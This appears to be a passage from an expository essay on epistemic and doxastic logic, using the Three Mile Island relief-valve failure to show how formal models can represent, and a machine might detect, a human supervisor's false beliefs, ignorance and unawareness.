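# Epistemic logic for detecting when a human supervisor's beliefs diverge from reality

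## Supervisors with false beliefs, and a logic that can describe them

Epistemic logic is the formal study of statements about what someone knows or believes, such as "the operator knows that the valve is closed". Logicians sometimes give the study of belief its own name, doxastic logic, because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. Philosophers gave the field its modern form in the 1950s and early 1960s, and it has since spread to computer science and economics. Since about 2013, a few researchers have applied it to supervisors, the people who watch an automated machine and correct it, such as pilots using autopilot or operators in a power station's control room. Supervisors sometimes have false beliefs about what their machine is doing, and the researchers ask whether logic can describe those beliefs precisely enough for the machine to detect them.

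### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of such a mistake comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The water cooling the reactor heated up and its pressure rose. At 2,255 pounds per square inch, a relief valve opened as designed and let steam and water out. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 and the valve should have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

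At Three Mile Island, a lamp in the control room led the operators to think that a valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the lamp showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not the valve's position. The plant had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. In a public summary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) states less precisely that the instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission's wording is better to reason with because, on its account, the lamp was accurate and the operators' error was to infer that the valve had closed from the fact that the signal had been sent.

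The operators had other evidence. One emergency procedure treated a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from when the valve had briefly opened, as it was supposed to. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. The Commission called this a clear indication of a leak, but nobody in the control room connected it with the valve.

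Meanwhile two large emergency pumps had started automatically and were pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators' instructors had taught them never to let the system fill completely, and the one water level they watched was rising. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than a tenth of that flow. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held, and much of the core was eventually above the water. The Commission judged that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience for the company if the operators had realised that the valve was open and had closed the backup valve behind it. Leaving the emergency pumps running would also have been enough.

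### Two possible worlds

Logicians describe a state of mind like the operators' using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, specified only as far as the problem requires. The statements that matter here are *sent* (the signal to close has gone out) and *closed* (the valve is closed). Two worlds are enough. In Stuck, the actual world, *sent* is true and *closed* is false. In Shut, both are true.

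An accessibility relation then records which worlds a person has not ruled out. It is easiest to picture as arrows, with an arrow running from one world to another if a person in the first would consider the second possible. The worlds, the arrows and a list of which statements are true in each world together make up a Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke. Logicians interpreted knowledge and belief through such alternatives before the standard version of these models existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka supplied the possible-worlds interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which became the field's founding text.

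The logic uses two operators, B for what the person believes and K for what the person knows. B *p* is true at a world if *p* is true at every world that the person's belief arrows reach from there. K *p* is defined the same way, but with a separate set of knowledge arrows. Knowledge needs its own arrows because people believe more than they know, so their beliefs rule out worlds that their information does not.

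The operator at Three Mile Island took only one possibility seriously, the one with the valve closed. So the belief arrow from Stuck leads to Shut, and the belief arrow from Shut leads back to Shut. There are no others. The truth of B(*closed*) at the actual world now follows by inspection:

1. The actual world is Stuck.
2. The only world that a belief arrow reaches from Stuck is Shut.
3. *Closed* is true at Shut.
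4. *Closed* is therefore true at every world that belief arrows reach from Stuck, so B(*closed*) is true at Stuck.
5. *Closed* itself is false at Stuck, so B(*closed*) ∧ ¬*closed* is true there.

The last line has the general form B *p* ∧ ¬*p*, a false belief.

K(*closed*) is false at Stuck. Nobody can have information that rules out the world they are actually in, so a knowledge arrow must run from Stuck to itself, and *closed* is false there. *Sent* is true at both worlds, so K(*sent*) is true however the remaining arrows run. In the model, the operator therefore knows *sent*, which is all the lamp could show, but is wrong about the valve.

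### The axioms, and why S5 fails for belief

The arrows so far describe one story about one valve. Logicians want principles that hold for any story, and each of the usual principles corresponds to a condition on the arrows. The rest of this section uses five of these principles. The letters that name them are historical, and the axiom K is not the operator K.

- Axiom K: a person who knows that *p* implies *q*, and knows *p*, also knows *q*; it holds for every pattern of arrows, and it is the source of the unrealistic result that people know all the logical consequences of what they know.
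- Axiom T: whatever a person knows is true, K *p* → *p*; it corresponds to a reflexive relation, in which every world has an arrow to itself.
- Axiom D: a person who believes *p* does not also believe its opposite, B *p* → ¬B ¬*p*; it corresponds to a serial relation, in which at least one arrow leaves every world.
- Axiom 4: a person who believes *p* believes that they believe it, B *p* → B B *p*; it corresponds to a transitive relation, in which any two arrows laid end to end have a single arrow covering the same journey.
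- Axiom 5: a person who does not believe *p* believes that they do not believe it, ¬B *p* → B ¬B *p*; it corresponds to a Euclidean relation, in which any two worlds reached from the same place also reach each other.

Each of these axioms has a version for K and a version for B, and the versions we accept define the logic. S5 consists of the axioms K, T and 5, from which 4 follows. KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5. Many authors use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, including the computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi in their 1995 textbook.

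S5 cannot describe the operator's false belief because it contains T. For belief, T is B *p* → *p*, which means that whatever the operator believes is true. B(*closed*) would then imply that the valve was closed, when it was open. T also requires a belief arrow from Stuck to itself, and because the valve is open in Stuck, adding that arrow makes B(*closed*) false there. An S5 model can still describe an operator who is unsure about the valve or right about it. Hintikka and Fagin et al. treat the failure of T as the difference between belief and knowledge.

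KD45 drops T and keeps the weaker D, and the two arrows of the Three Mile Island model satisfy all its conditions. Each world has an arrow leaving it, so the relation is serial. Every two-step path ends at Shut, and both worlds have a direct arrow to Shut, so the relation is transitive. Every arrow ends at Shut, and Shut has an arrow to itself, so the relation is Euclidean. B(*closed*) ∧ ¬*closed* is still true at Stuck, where the operator's beliefs are consistent and the operator is fully aware of them, but is wrong about the valve.

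Axiom K lets us trace the operator's mistake formally. The operator believed *sent*, which was true, and also believed that *sent* implies *closed*, which was false in the actual world. B(*closed*) follows from these two beliefs by axiom K for belief. The reasoning was valid, so correcting the operator would require challenging the conditional, which is a belief about how the machine works. The operator already believed that the signal had gone out, so repeating this would not help.

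KD45 also implies that people believe each of their beliefs is correct. In a Euclidean relation, any world that an arrow reaches has an arrow to itself, so B *p* → *p* is true in every world a person considers possible, and B(B *p* → *p*) holds for every *p*. It follows that B(B *p* ∧ ¬*p*) is never true, so a person who fits KD45 cannot hold a particular belief while believing it is false. Asking the operators at Three Mile Island which of their beliefs were wrong would therefore have been useless, although asking them whether the valve was closed would not. Only another observer can assert B *p* ∧ ¬*p* about a person while the person still holds the belief.

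### Believing that one knows

S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief do not combine smoothly. Most logicians want knowledge to imply belief, K *p* → B *p*, which requires every belief arrow to be a knowledge arrow too. The belief arrow from Stuck to Shut is therefore also a knowledge arrow. S5 makes the knowledge relation symmetric, which adds an arrow back from Shut to Stuck. Shut is the only world the operator believes possible, and a knowledge arrow now leads from it to a world where the valve is open, so K(*closed*) is false at Shut. The operator therefore believes that the valve is closed and also believes that they do not know it.

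That is a poor description of a crew that relied on the lamp for more than two hours, and the problem extends beyond this example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frans Voorbraak showed in 1993 that if knowledge satisfies axiom 5, belief satisfies D, and knowledge implies belief, then anyone who believes that they know *p* really does know it. Nobody could then be wrong in believing "I know the valve is closed." Suppose we add the plausible principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they know it, B *p* → B K *p*. Belief and knowledge then become equivalent, as Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had shown in 1986, and the logic can no longer represent false belief.

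Wiebe van der Hoek proved in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles prevents the collapse. For a supervisor with a false belief, the natural one to give up is axiom 5 for knowledge (negative introspection), which Hintikka rejected and which remains in dispute. In the valve model, this means deleting the knowledge arrow from Shut back to Stuck. K(*closed*) is then true at Shut and still false at Stuck. So at the actual world the operator believes that they know the valve is closed, B K(*closed*), but does not know it, which is much closer to what happened. Anyone modeling a supervisor therefore has to choose the axioms for knowledge with false beliefs in mind, even if those beliefs are written with B.

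### Situation awareness and mode awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe these failures mainly in terms of situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the information in one's surroundings, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. The operators at Three Mile Island did reasonably well at perception. They saw the lamp, the falling pressure and the hot drain pipe. But they failed at comprehension, so they could not foresee that the core would lose its water.

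A narrower term, mode awareness, applies to automation that can run in several modes, such as an autopilot with several ways of descending. It is a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. The corresponding failure is mode confusion, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) traces to a discrepancy between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. For the logic, a mental model is best defined as a person's picture of how the machine works, such as "When the signal goes out, the valve closes." "The valve is closed now" is a belief about the machine's present state. At Three Mile Island, the operators based the second belief on the first, and both were false. A pilot may also fully understand every mode of an autopilot and still be wrong about which one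 is active.

Situation awareness is harder to define than B *p* ∧ ¬*p*. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies, and they report that the concept has no generally accepted operational definition. One critic they quote calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". They found 38 tools for measuring it, most with little evidence that they measure it well. The formula avoids much of this trouble because it concerns one statement and one person and has definite truth conditions. It does not give a supervisor a score, and it leaves out attention and skill.

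The measurement work still matters to anyone applying the formula, because it is the main body of experience in finding out what operators think. Moens and colleagues sort the tools into self-ratings, ratings by observers, physiological measures and probes, which are questions about the situation with right and wrong answers. Probes have the best support, particularly Endsley's SAGAT technique. A wrong answer to the probe "Is the relief valve closed?" is about as close to direct evidence of a false belief as the field gets. But probes interrupt the work, and researchers have used the tools more often in simulators than in real operations. Eye tracking can run continuously without questions, but it mainly measures perception. It can show that Zewe looked at a temperature reading, but not how he interpreted it.

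### The two parts of the formula

Wang and Pinto found few attempts to use epistemic logic to reason about human operators, and they suggest that a shortage of usable tools is one reason. Tools alone would not supply the arrows, which the definitions above need to give B(*closed*) a truth value. In the valve example, the arrows came from the Commission's findings, which drew on testimony that the operators gave after the accident, so a computer in the control room at 4:05 that morning could not have obtained them the same way.

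Establishing B *p* ∧ ¬*p* would have required evidence about both the valve and the operators. Getting evidence about the valve is an engineering matter, though the plant had no direct measurement of the valve's position that morning. An item in the NRC's *Task II.D: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* later called for the control room to have position indication for such valves. A sensor of that kind can establish ¬*p*, but it provides no evidence about whether the operators believe *p*.

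To infer B *p*, the computer could have used what the panel displayed and what the operators did, but the events of that morning give reasons for caution about both. Two other lamps correctly showed that the valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of them, nobody knows why the operator missed the other, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed that no water was getting through. So the presence of a fact on the panel was poor evidence that the operators had noticed it. Their actions were ambiguous too. Frederick's decision to cut the emergency flow is consistent with a belief that the relief valve was closed, but he explained it by the rising water level and his fear of overfilling the system. The operators finally stopped the leak by shutting the backup valve at 6:22, but by one of Frederick's accounts they did so because they could think of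 nothing else to try, so they may still have believed that the relief valve was closed. This leaves open what evidence would let a machine establish B *p* ∧ ¬*p* about a person.

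## Ignorance, false belief and unawareness

The operators at Three Mile Island left the backup valve open for more than two hours. A false belief that the relief valve had closed would explain this, but so would other gaps in their understanding. A machine designed to detect false beliefs has to distinguish them from at least three other conditions in which a person might behave the same way. In the valve examples below, *p* is *closed*, the statement that the relief valve is closed.

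- Ignorance, ¬K *p*: an operator remembers that the lamp shows only the signal, considers Stuck and Shut both possible, and so does not know that the valve is closed.
- False belief, B *p* ∧ ¬*p*: an operator takes the lamp as proof of the valve's position and is certain that the valve is closed, when it is open.
- Unrecognised ignorance, ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*: the lamp has failed and would look the same whatever the valve did, so an operator who relies on it does not know that the valve is closed, and does not know that they do not know.
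- Unawareness, ¬A *p*, where A *p* means that the person has *p* in mind: a trainee watching the water level has never heard of the relief valve and has no opinion about it.

These conditions overlap. People can know only what is true, so anyone who falsely believes *p* also fails to know it. The operator who remembers what the lamp shows knows that they do not know *p*, K ¬K *p*, and can send someone to check. A person with a false belief, unrecognised ignorance or no awareness of the valve cannot report that condition, and the reason differs in each case.

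### Not knowing that one does not know

The formula ¬K *p* is true of people with very different beliefs. When the valve is open, nobody can know that it is closed, so ¬K(*closed*) is true even of a technician who is looking at the open valve. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, draws finer distinctions. A person is ignorant of the fact that *p* if *p* is true and they do not know it (*p* ∧ ¬K *p*). A person is ignorant whether *p* if they know neither *p* nor its negation (¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬*p*). The operators at Three Mile Island were ignorant of the fact that the valve was open. They were also ignorant whether it was closed, although in ordinary English that phrase would suggest they had doubts.

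The philosopher Kit Fine studied ignorance of one's own ignorance. The formula I *p* means that a person is ignorant whether *p*. Rumsfeld ignorance, named after the US defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns", is I *p* ∧ ¬K I *p*, meaning that the person is ignorant whether *p* and does not know it. Second-order ignorance is I I *p*, ignorance whether one is ignorant. As Fan reports, Fine showed that the two coincide in S4, the logic of knowledge that has axioms K, T and 4 but lacks 5. He also showed that nobody can know that they are in Rumsfeld ignorance.

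The second result is surprising, since it seems that people could go through everything they know and notice that *closed* is missing. But suppose an operator knew that they were second-order ignorant about the valve. They would then be second-order ignorant in every world that a knowledge arrow reaches from their own. From any such world, another arrow must lead to a world where they know whether the valve is closed, since otherwise they would know that they were ignorant. There, by axiom 4, they also know that they know, so they are not second-order ignorant. But knowledge arrows in S4 are transitive, so an arrow also leads to that world from the operator's original one, which contradicts the supposition. A person who completed the search would learn that they did not know whether the valve was closed, and so would no longer be second-order ignorant.

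The argument is shorter for ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*. Knowing the whole formula would mean knowing its first half, K ¬K *p*, but its second half is the negation of K ¬K *p*.

### Why nobody can report a current false belief

The arrows of a KD45 model already rule out the belief "I believe *p* and *p* is false". A proof from the axioms shows which assumptions are responsible:

1. Suppose that B(B *p* ∧ ¬*p*).
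2. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes both parts, so B B *p* and B ¬*p*.
3. By axiom 4, B ¬*p* implies B B ¬*p*.
4. Combining B B *p* with B B ¬*p* gives B(B *p* ∧ B ¬*p*).
5. Axiom D makes B *p* ∧ B ¬*p* impossible. The person believes all logical truths, including this one, so B ¬(B *p* ∧ B ¬*p*).
6. Lines 4 and 5 ascribe to the person a belief and its opposite, which axiom D forbids. The supposition is therefore false.

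Besides D and 4, the proof uses axiom K and necessitation, the rule that people believe every logical truth. Rieger treats both as basic assumptions in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*. Axiom 5 could replace axiom 4, but the proof needs one of them. Someone with no insight into their own beliefs might believe that the valve is open, yet accept a colleague's claim that they believe it is closed. The result also applies only to the present. The operators at Three Mile Island later testified that they had been wrong.

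The strength of belief that B represents also matters. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher, 2014) follows the logician Wolfgang Lenzen in distinguishing strong belief, which is certainty, from weak belief, which is a probability above some threshold of at least one half. KD45 describes strong belief. An operator who is 90% confident in each of 20 independent gauges weakly believes each reading, but the chance that at least one is wrong is about 88%, so they also weakly believe that the readings are not all correct. The operator can therefore reasonably suspect that at least one of their beliefs is false, but cannot say which, because they think each reading is more likely to be right than wrong.

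An outside observer, however, can consistently believe that someone else's belief is false. If Bₘ stands for the machine's beliefs and Bₒ for the operator's, this is written Bₘ(Bₒ *p* ∧ ¬*p*). The formula implies Bₘ ¬*p*, so the machine can hold this belief only if it also has its own view about the valve. The proof also applies to the machine's beliefs about itself. When the operator is certain that the valve is closed and the machine's sensors indicate that it is open, each can consistently regard the other as mistaken, and the logic does not determine which of them is right.

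A record of errors would also be less informative than a record of beliefs. In *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, Fan (2024) studies a language, first proposed by Steinsvold, whose only modal operator is W, with W *p* meaning B *p* ∧ ¬*p*. In general this language cannot express ordinary belief. W(*closed*) is false whether the human operator correctly believes that the valve is closed or has no idea, so a log of false beliefs would not distinguish the two cases. Once the log contains a single error *q*, though, the rest of the operator's beliefs become expressible, because they believe *p* exactly when they falsely believe *p* ∧ *q*.

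### Never having considered the question

A standard possible-worlds model cannot represent the trainee who has never heard of the relief valve. Necessitation implies that the trainee knows *closed* ∨ ¬*closed*, although they have never considered either possibility. Economists have encountered the same problem. *Interactive Unawareness* recounts a result that no standard model captures unawareness adequately, because a person in such a model who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

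One argument for this starts from three plausible assumptions, with U *p* for "the person is unaware of *p*":

1. U *p* → ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*: a person who is unaware of *p* does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
2. ¬K U *p*: nobody knows that they are unaware of some particular *p*.
3. U *p* → U U *p*: a person who is unaware of *p* is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose U *p* is true. Assumption 3 gives U U *p*, and assumption 1, applied to U *p*, then gives ¬K ¬K U *p*. But by assumption 2, ¬K U *p* is true in every world, so necessitation gives K ¬K U *p*, a contradiction. U *p* can therefore never be true. Giving up necessitation does not help much, because if U *p* is true, the person still does not know ¬K U *p*, which is true in every world. Every statement implies ¬K U *p*, so a person who knows the consequences of what they know must then know nothing.

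Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoided the problem by representing awareness separately from belief. In a preliminary report, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), they proposed that people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it, and they developed the idea in a full paper of the same title (1988). Each world has a list of the statements the person is aware of there, and A *p* is true if *p* is on the list. The arrows work as before, but B *p* now means only implicit belief. Explicit belief, the kind a person can act on, is B *p* ∧ A *p*. The trainee's list contains statements about the water level but not *closed* or *closed* ∨ ¬*closed*, so they have no explicit belief about the valve, whichever worlds the arrows lead to.

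The list can contain any statements. A person may be aware of *p* and of *p* → *q* but not of *q*, so awareness logic also describes people who fail to draw conclusions. When the sump alarm sounded at Three Mile Island, an operator who knew that water in the sump meant a leak would have believed implicitly that something was leaking. The belief would have become explicit only when they put the two facts together. The weakness of this approach is that the modeller simply writes down what the person has in mind, without explaining it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) objects that explicit knowledge in such a logic is only a filtered version of what each world already contained.

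Fagin and Halpern acknowledged that their notion of awareness has several interpretations. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) separates failing to attend to something from being unable to conceive of it. Its example of inattention is Inspector Gregory, who does not think about the dog that did nothing in the night until Sherlock Holmes mentions it. Similarly, a question is enough to remind an experienced operator who has forgotten the relief valve, but the trainee needs an explanation of what the valve is. A probe such as "Is the relief valve closed?" therefore draws attention to the valve and removes the inattention it was supposed to detect.

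If awareness of a statement requires awareness of its parts, then nobody can explicitly know "I am unaware that the valve is closed", because thinking it requires awareness of the valve. The trainee could still know in general that there are things about the plant that have never occurred to them. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, point out that the earlier awareness logic cannot express this unless there is a particular fact that the person knows they are unaware of. They add quantifiers to express "there is some fact of which I am unaware", but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula of the new logic is valid.

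*An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2026) treats awareness as knowledge that something exists. In its example, Ann leaves a museum and sees a parked car that, unknown to her, is an unmarked police car. A message then tells her that her self-driving taxi has arrived, but it is out of sight around the corner. Ann is aware of the police car *de re*, meaning that she is aware of the object itself, whether or not she knows what it is. She is aware of the taxi *de dicto*, meaning that she knows a taxi is nearby but not which object it is. Formally, R φ is true if some object has property φ in the actual world and exists in every world the person cannot rule out. D φ is true if each of those worlds contains an object with property φ, even if it is a different object in each.

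The operators at Three Mile Island were aware of a leaking valve *de re*, because the relief valve was leaking and they knew it existed. They were not aware of a leak *de dicto*, because they had not ruled out a world without one. *De re* awareness is thus compatible with a false belief about the same object. Naumov and Pavlova's logic cannot represent that false belief because it has no belief operator. It also fits the trainee poorly. Its axioms include D φ → K D φ and negative introspection for knowledge, which together imply ¬D φ → K ¬D φ. A trainee who is not aware of any relief valve would therefore know that they are not aware of one. That describes someone wondering whether the plant has a relief valve better than someone who has never heard of one. For a person who has never considered *p*, Fagin and Halpern's list remains the better tool, although it explains less.

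### Three links between knowledge and belief

Separating false belief from unrecognised ignorance requires a logic that contains both B and K, and such a logic needs axioms connecting them. Three are common, and each corresponds to a condition on the arrows:

- K *p* → B *p*: people believe what they know. Every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow.
- B *p* → K B *p*: people know what they believe. Wherever a knowledge arrow leads to a world and a belief arrow leads on from it, a belief arrow covers the whole journey.
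- B *p* → B K *p*: people who are certain of something believe that they know it. Wherever a belief arrow leads to a world and a knowledge arrow leads on from it, a belief arrow covers the whole journey.

Aucher traces K *p* → B *p* and B *p* → K B *p* to Hintikka, and regards B *p* → B K *p* as characteristic of strong belief. This last axiom would be a poor one for weak belief, because someone with one ticket in a large lottery thinks it will probably lose but need not think they know this. The axiom B *p* → K B *p* matters for detection because it implies that people can accurately answer questions about their own beliefs, and so that an operator who is wrong about the valve can still correctly report what they believe about it.

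With negative introspection for knowledge and axiom D for belief, these links produce the collapse that Kraus and Lehmann found. To prove it, take any *p* that the operator believes:

1. B *p*, by assumption.
2. B K *p*, from line 1 and the axiom B *p* → B K *p*.
3. Suppose that the operator does not in fact know *p*, so ¬K *p*.
4. K ¬K *p*, from line 3 by negative introspection.
5. B ¬K *p*, from line 4, because people believe what they know.
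6. Lines 2 and 5 ascribe to the operator the beliefs K *p* and ¬K *p*, which axiom D forbids.
7. The supposition in line 3 is therefore false, and K *p* is true.

This proves B *p* → K *p*. Since whatever is known is true, B *p* → *p* also holds, and B *p* ∧ ¬*p* is impossible. These axioms therefore cannot describe the operators at Three Mile Island, who believed the relief valve was closed when it was open.

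The proof does not use B *p* → K B *p*, but van der Hoek's result shows that it needs all four of the other principles. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) checked the central step, B K *p* → K *p*, in PVS, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof, so the result does not depend on a slip in the reasoning.

### Ways out of the collapse

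Few logicians want to give up axiom D for strong belief, and some have given up K *p* → B *p* instead. Voorbraak did so for "objective knowledge", which anything that processes information can have. A thermostat, for example, has knowledge in this sense but no beliefs. Halpern kept K *p* → B *p* for plain facts such as *closed*, but not for statements about knowledge, which blocks line 5 of the proof. Aucher finds this restriction somewhat ad hoc. There is little reason to make either change for human supervisors, who do believe what they know.

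Dropping B *p* → B K *p* makes false belief possible again, but lines 2 to 7 of the proof, the first half of the collapse, still show that B K *p* → K *p*. An operator who believes that they know the valve is closed therefore cannot be wrong. They can have false beliefs only if they do not take those beliefs to be knowledge. This would suit someone who thought the valve was probably closed and meant to check. But KD45 makes B too strong for such opinions, because it implies that a person who believes each of 20 readings is right believes that all 20 are right. Dropping B *p* → B K *p* also leaves B too weak to represent certainty.

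That leaves negative introspection, which Stalnaker (2006) rejects in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* for a reason that closely fits the valve case. He takes belief to be subjective certainty, so a person who believes something also believes that they know it. If they are mistaken, they do not know it, but they cannot know that they do not know, because they are certain that they do. Line 4 of the proof is therefore false of exactly the people the logic ought to describe. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2017) also omits negative introspection from Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL), a logic of pilot error. Its predecessor, Agent Safety Logic (ASL), omits it too, and Alves and colleagues call ASL's version of this choice contrived.

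In Stalnaker's combination of S4 for knowledge, KD45 for belief and all three links, B *p* is equivalent to ¬K ¬K *p*, as Lenzen had already noted. This means that a person is certain of *p* exactly when they do not know that they do not know it. In one direction, B *p* implies B K *p*, and consistency then gives ¬B ¬K *p*. Since people believe what they know, ¬K ¬K *p* follows. In the other direction, a person who does not believe *p* knows that they do not believe it. They can infer that they do not know it either, so K ¬K *p*.

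Unrecognised ignorance, ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*, is then equivalent to belief without knowledge, B *p* ∧ ¬K *p*. It includes every false belief, but also true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, so a machine that detects it has not necessarily detected an error. The equivalence also shows why unawareness needs its own operator. The trainee has no belief about the relief valve, so without a list of what they are aware of, the logic implies that they know they do not know whether it is closed.

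Stalnaker keeps axiom 4, which says that people who know something know that they know it, but this axiom is also disputed. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against it using knowledge that has a margin of error, such as an estimate of a distant tree's height. An operator's reading of a needle on a dial has a similar margin of error. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* examines two versions of Stalnaker's theory that are equivalent if axiom 4 holds. Without axiom 4, the logic of belief stays the same in one version, but in the other it changes so much that a complete set of axioms requires an infinite series of conditions. So a modeller who drops both introspection axioms for knowledge can no longer assume that B *p* and ¬K ¬K *p* are interchangeable.

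### A supervisor who is right by luck

Alves and colleagues mention a compromise, axiom 4.4, but do not examine its effects. It keeps negative introspection for true statements only: *p* → (¬K *p* → K ¬K *p*). This allows false beliefs, because if the operator believes the valve is closed when it is open, the axiom does not require them to know that they do not know it is closed. The axiom does cause a problem when the operator's belief is true.

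Suppose *p* is true and the operator believes it, but does not know it. Axiom 4.4 gives K ¬K *p*, and therefore B ¬K *p*. The axiom B *p* → B K *p* gives B K *p*. The operator would then have contradictory beliefs, so they must know *p* after all. This proves *p* ∧ B *p* → K *p*. The converse holds because people know only truths and believe what they know. K *p* is therefore equivalent to *p* ∧ B *p*, which means that every true belief counts as knowledge.

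In another case, the operator's lamp is broken and always indicates a closed valve, but the valve happens to be closed. Three worlds are enough to describe this. In Lucky, the actual world, the lamp is broken and the valve is closed. In Open, the lamp is broken and the valve is open. In Trusted, the lamp works and the valve is closed. All belief arrows lead to Trusted because the operator is certain that the lamp works. The operator has the same information in Lucky and Open, so knowledge arrows run from both to all three worlds. The only knowledge arrow from Trusted leads back to itself.

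This model satisfies S4, KD45 and the three links. In Lucky, *closed* is true and the operator believes it, but K(*closed*) is false because of the arrow to Open. This seems right, since the operator would have been just as certain if the valve had stuck. Axiom 4.4 is compatible with the links only if we delete the arrow from Lucky to Open, which means assuming that the operator's information rules out an open valve, and a broken lamp cannot provide such information. With the arrow deleted, K(*closed*) would be true in Lucky and would become false if the valve reopened, although nothing had changed in the control room or in the operator's mind. Axiom 4.4 therefore leaves room for false belief only by treating a supervisor who is lucky the same as one who has good evidence.

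Stalnaker considers other ways to define knowledge in terms of belief. One, proposed by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, counts a true belief as knowledge if no further truth would lead the person to give it up. The lucky operator's belief fails this test because they would lose confidence in it if they learned that the lamp was broken. But the test is arguably too strict. Even if the valve really is closed and a working sensor confirms it, the operator might then learn, correctly, that the drain pipe is at 285°F and wrongly conclude that the valve is open. A true but misleading fact would have overturned a belief that had seemed to be knowledge. According to Aucher, Stalnaker accepts that surviving every truth is sufficient for knowledge but denies that it is necessary. His logic therefore leaves some cases undecided, and knowledge has no definition in terms of belief within it.

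In this logic, if all of a person's beliefs are true, then all of them are knowledge. When every belief is true, the actual world is among those the person considers possible, so a belief arrow runs from it to itself. Any knowledge arrow leaving the actual world starts where that belief arrow ends, so by the condition for B *p* → B K *p* it must also be a belief arrow. Belief and knowledge therefore coincide. So a supervisor who is right by luck always has a false belief about something else, as the operator in Lucky does about the lamp. A monitor that compared only the operator's belief about the valve with the valve's position would find no discrepancy. It would miss the false belief about the lamp, the mistake most likely to cause a discrepancy later.

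This principle is questionable, though Aucher finds it intuitively correct. Suppose an operator reads the only working gauge in a row of ten identical gauges and has no opinion about the other nine. None of their beliefs need be false, so the reading counts as knowledge in the logic, even though they chose that gauge by luck.

*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) makes the more general objection that Stalnaker's axioms are plausible only because they use "knowledge" in two senses, one based on evidence a person has and the other on evidence that could be found. The paper proposes separate operators for what a person knows and what they could come to know. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators did not know that the relief valve was open, but they could have found out by closing the backup valve and watching whether the pressure recovered.

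## What an operator can know from the display

The operators at Three Mile Island could not learn from the valve lamp whether the valve was closed. An engineer could have worked this out from the wiring before the plant opened, without knowing what the operators believed. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) turn this kind of check into a general method. They describe a machine and its display, work out what an operator could know from them, and compare that with what the operator needs to know.

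### Runs and local states

In the models so far, someone had to draw the arrows by hand. Moses and Shamo derive them from a description of the system, which they divide into the human operator, the machine and the environment. At any moment each has a local state, which is all the information available to it. The three local states together make up a global state. A run is a complete history of the system, giving its global state at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the set R contains every run the design allows.

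The possible worlds are now moments in runs. Knowledge arrows connect two moments if the operator has the same local state at both. K *p* is therefore true at a given moment if *p* is true at every moment, in every run in R, at which the operator has the same local state as at the given moment.

So what an operator knows depends on what else could have happened. Moses and Shamo give the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light never fails, a driver who sees that it is off knows that the fluid is above the critical level, although it may be leaking. If R also contains a run in which the fluid is low and the light has failed, the same driver does not know that the fluid is above the critical level.

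This notion of knowledge ignores the effort of working things out. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) applies it even to a light switch, which in the ON position "knows" that the lamp is shining if nothing in the lamp can fail. For a person, K is best understood as an upper limit, covering everything a perfect reasoner familiar with every possible run could conclude from the person's local state. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so K obeys S5, which means that nobody can know anything false. Moses and Shamo need a separate notion to represent mistakes.

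### Bounded knowledge

They identify two sources of an operator's knowledge. One is the display. The other is the mental model, which they treat as a collection of inferences that the operator has learned to make about the machine. They write K̂ *p* to mean that the operator "boundedly" knows *p*, and they calculate what the operator boundedly knows in three steps:

1. List the basic facts that the operator reads from the display.
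2. Add the conclusions that the operator draws automatically. A driver who reads 70 mph in a residential zone knows at once that they are speeding.
3. Apply the rules in the operator's mental model, each of the form "if these facts hold, conclude *q*", once only.

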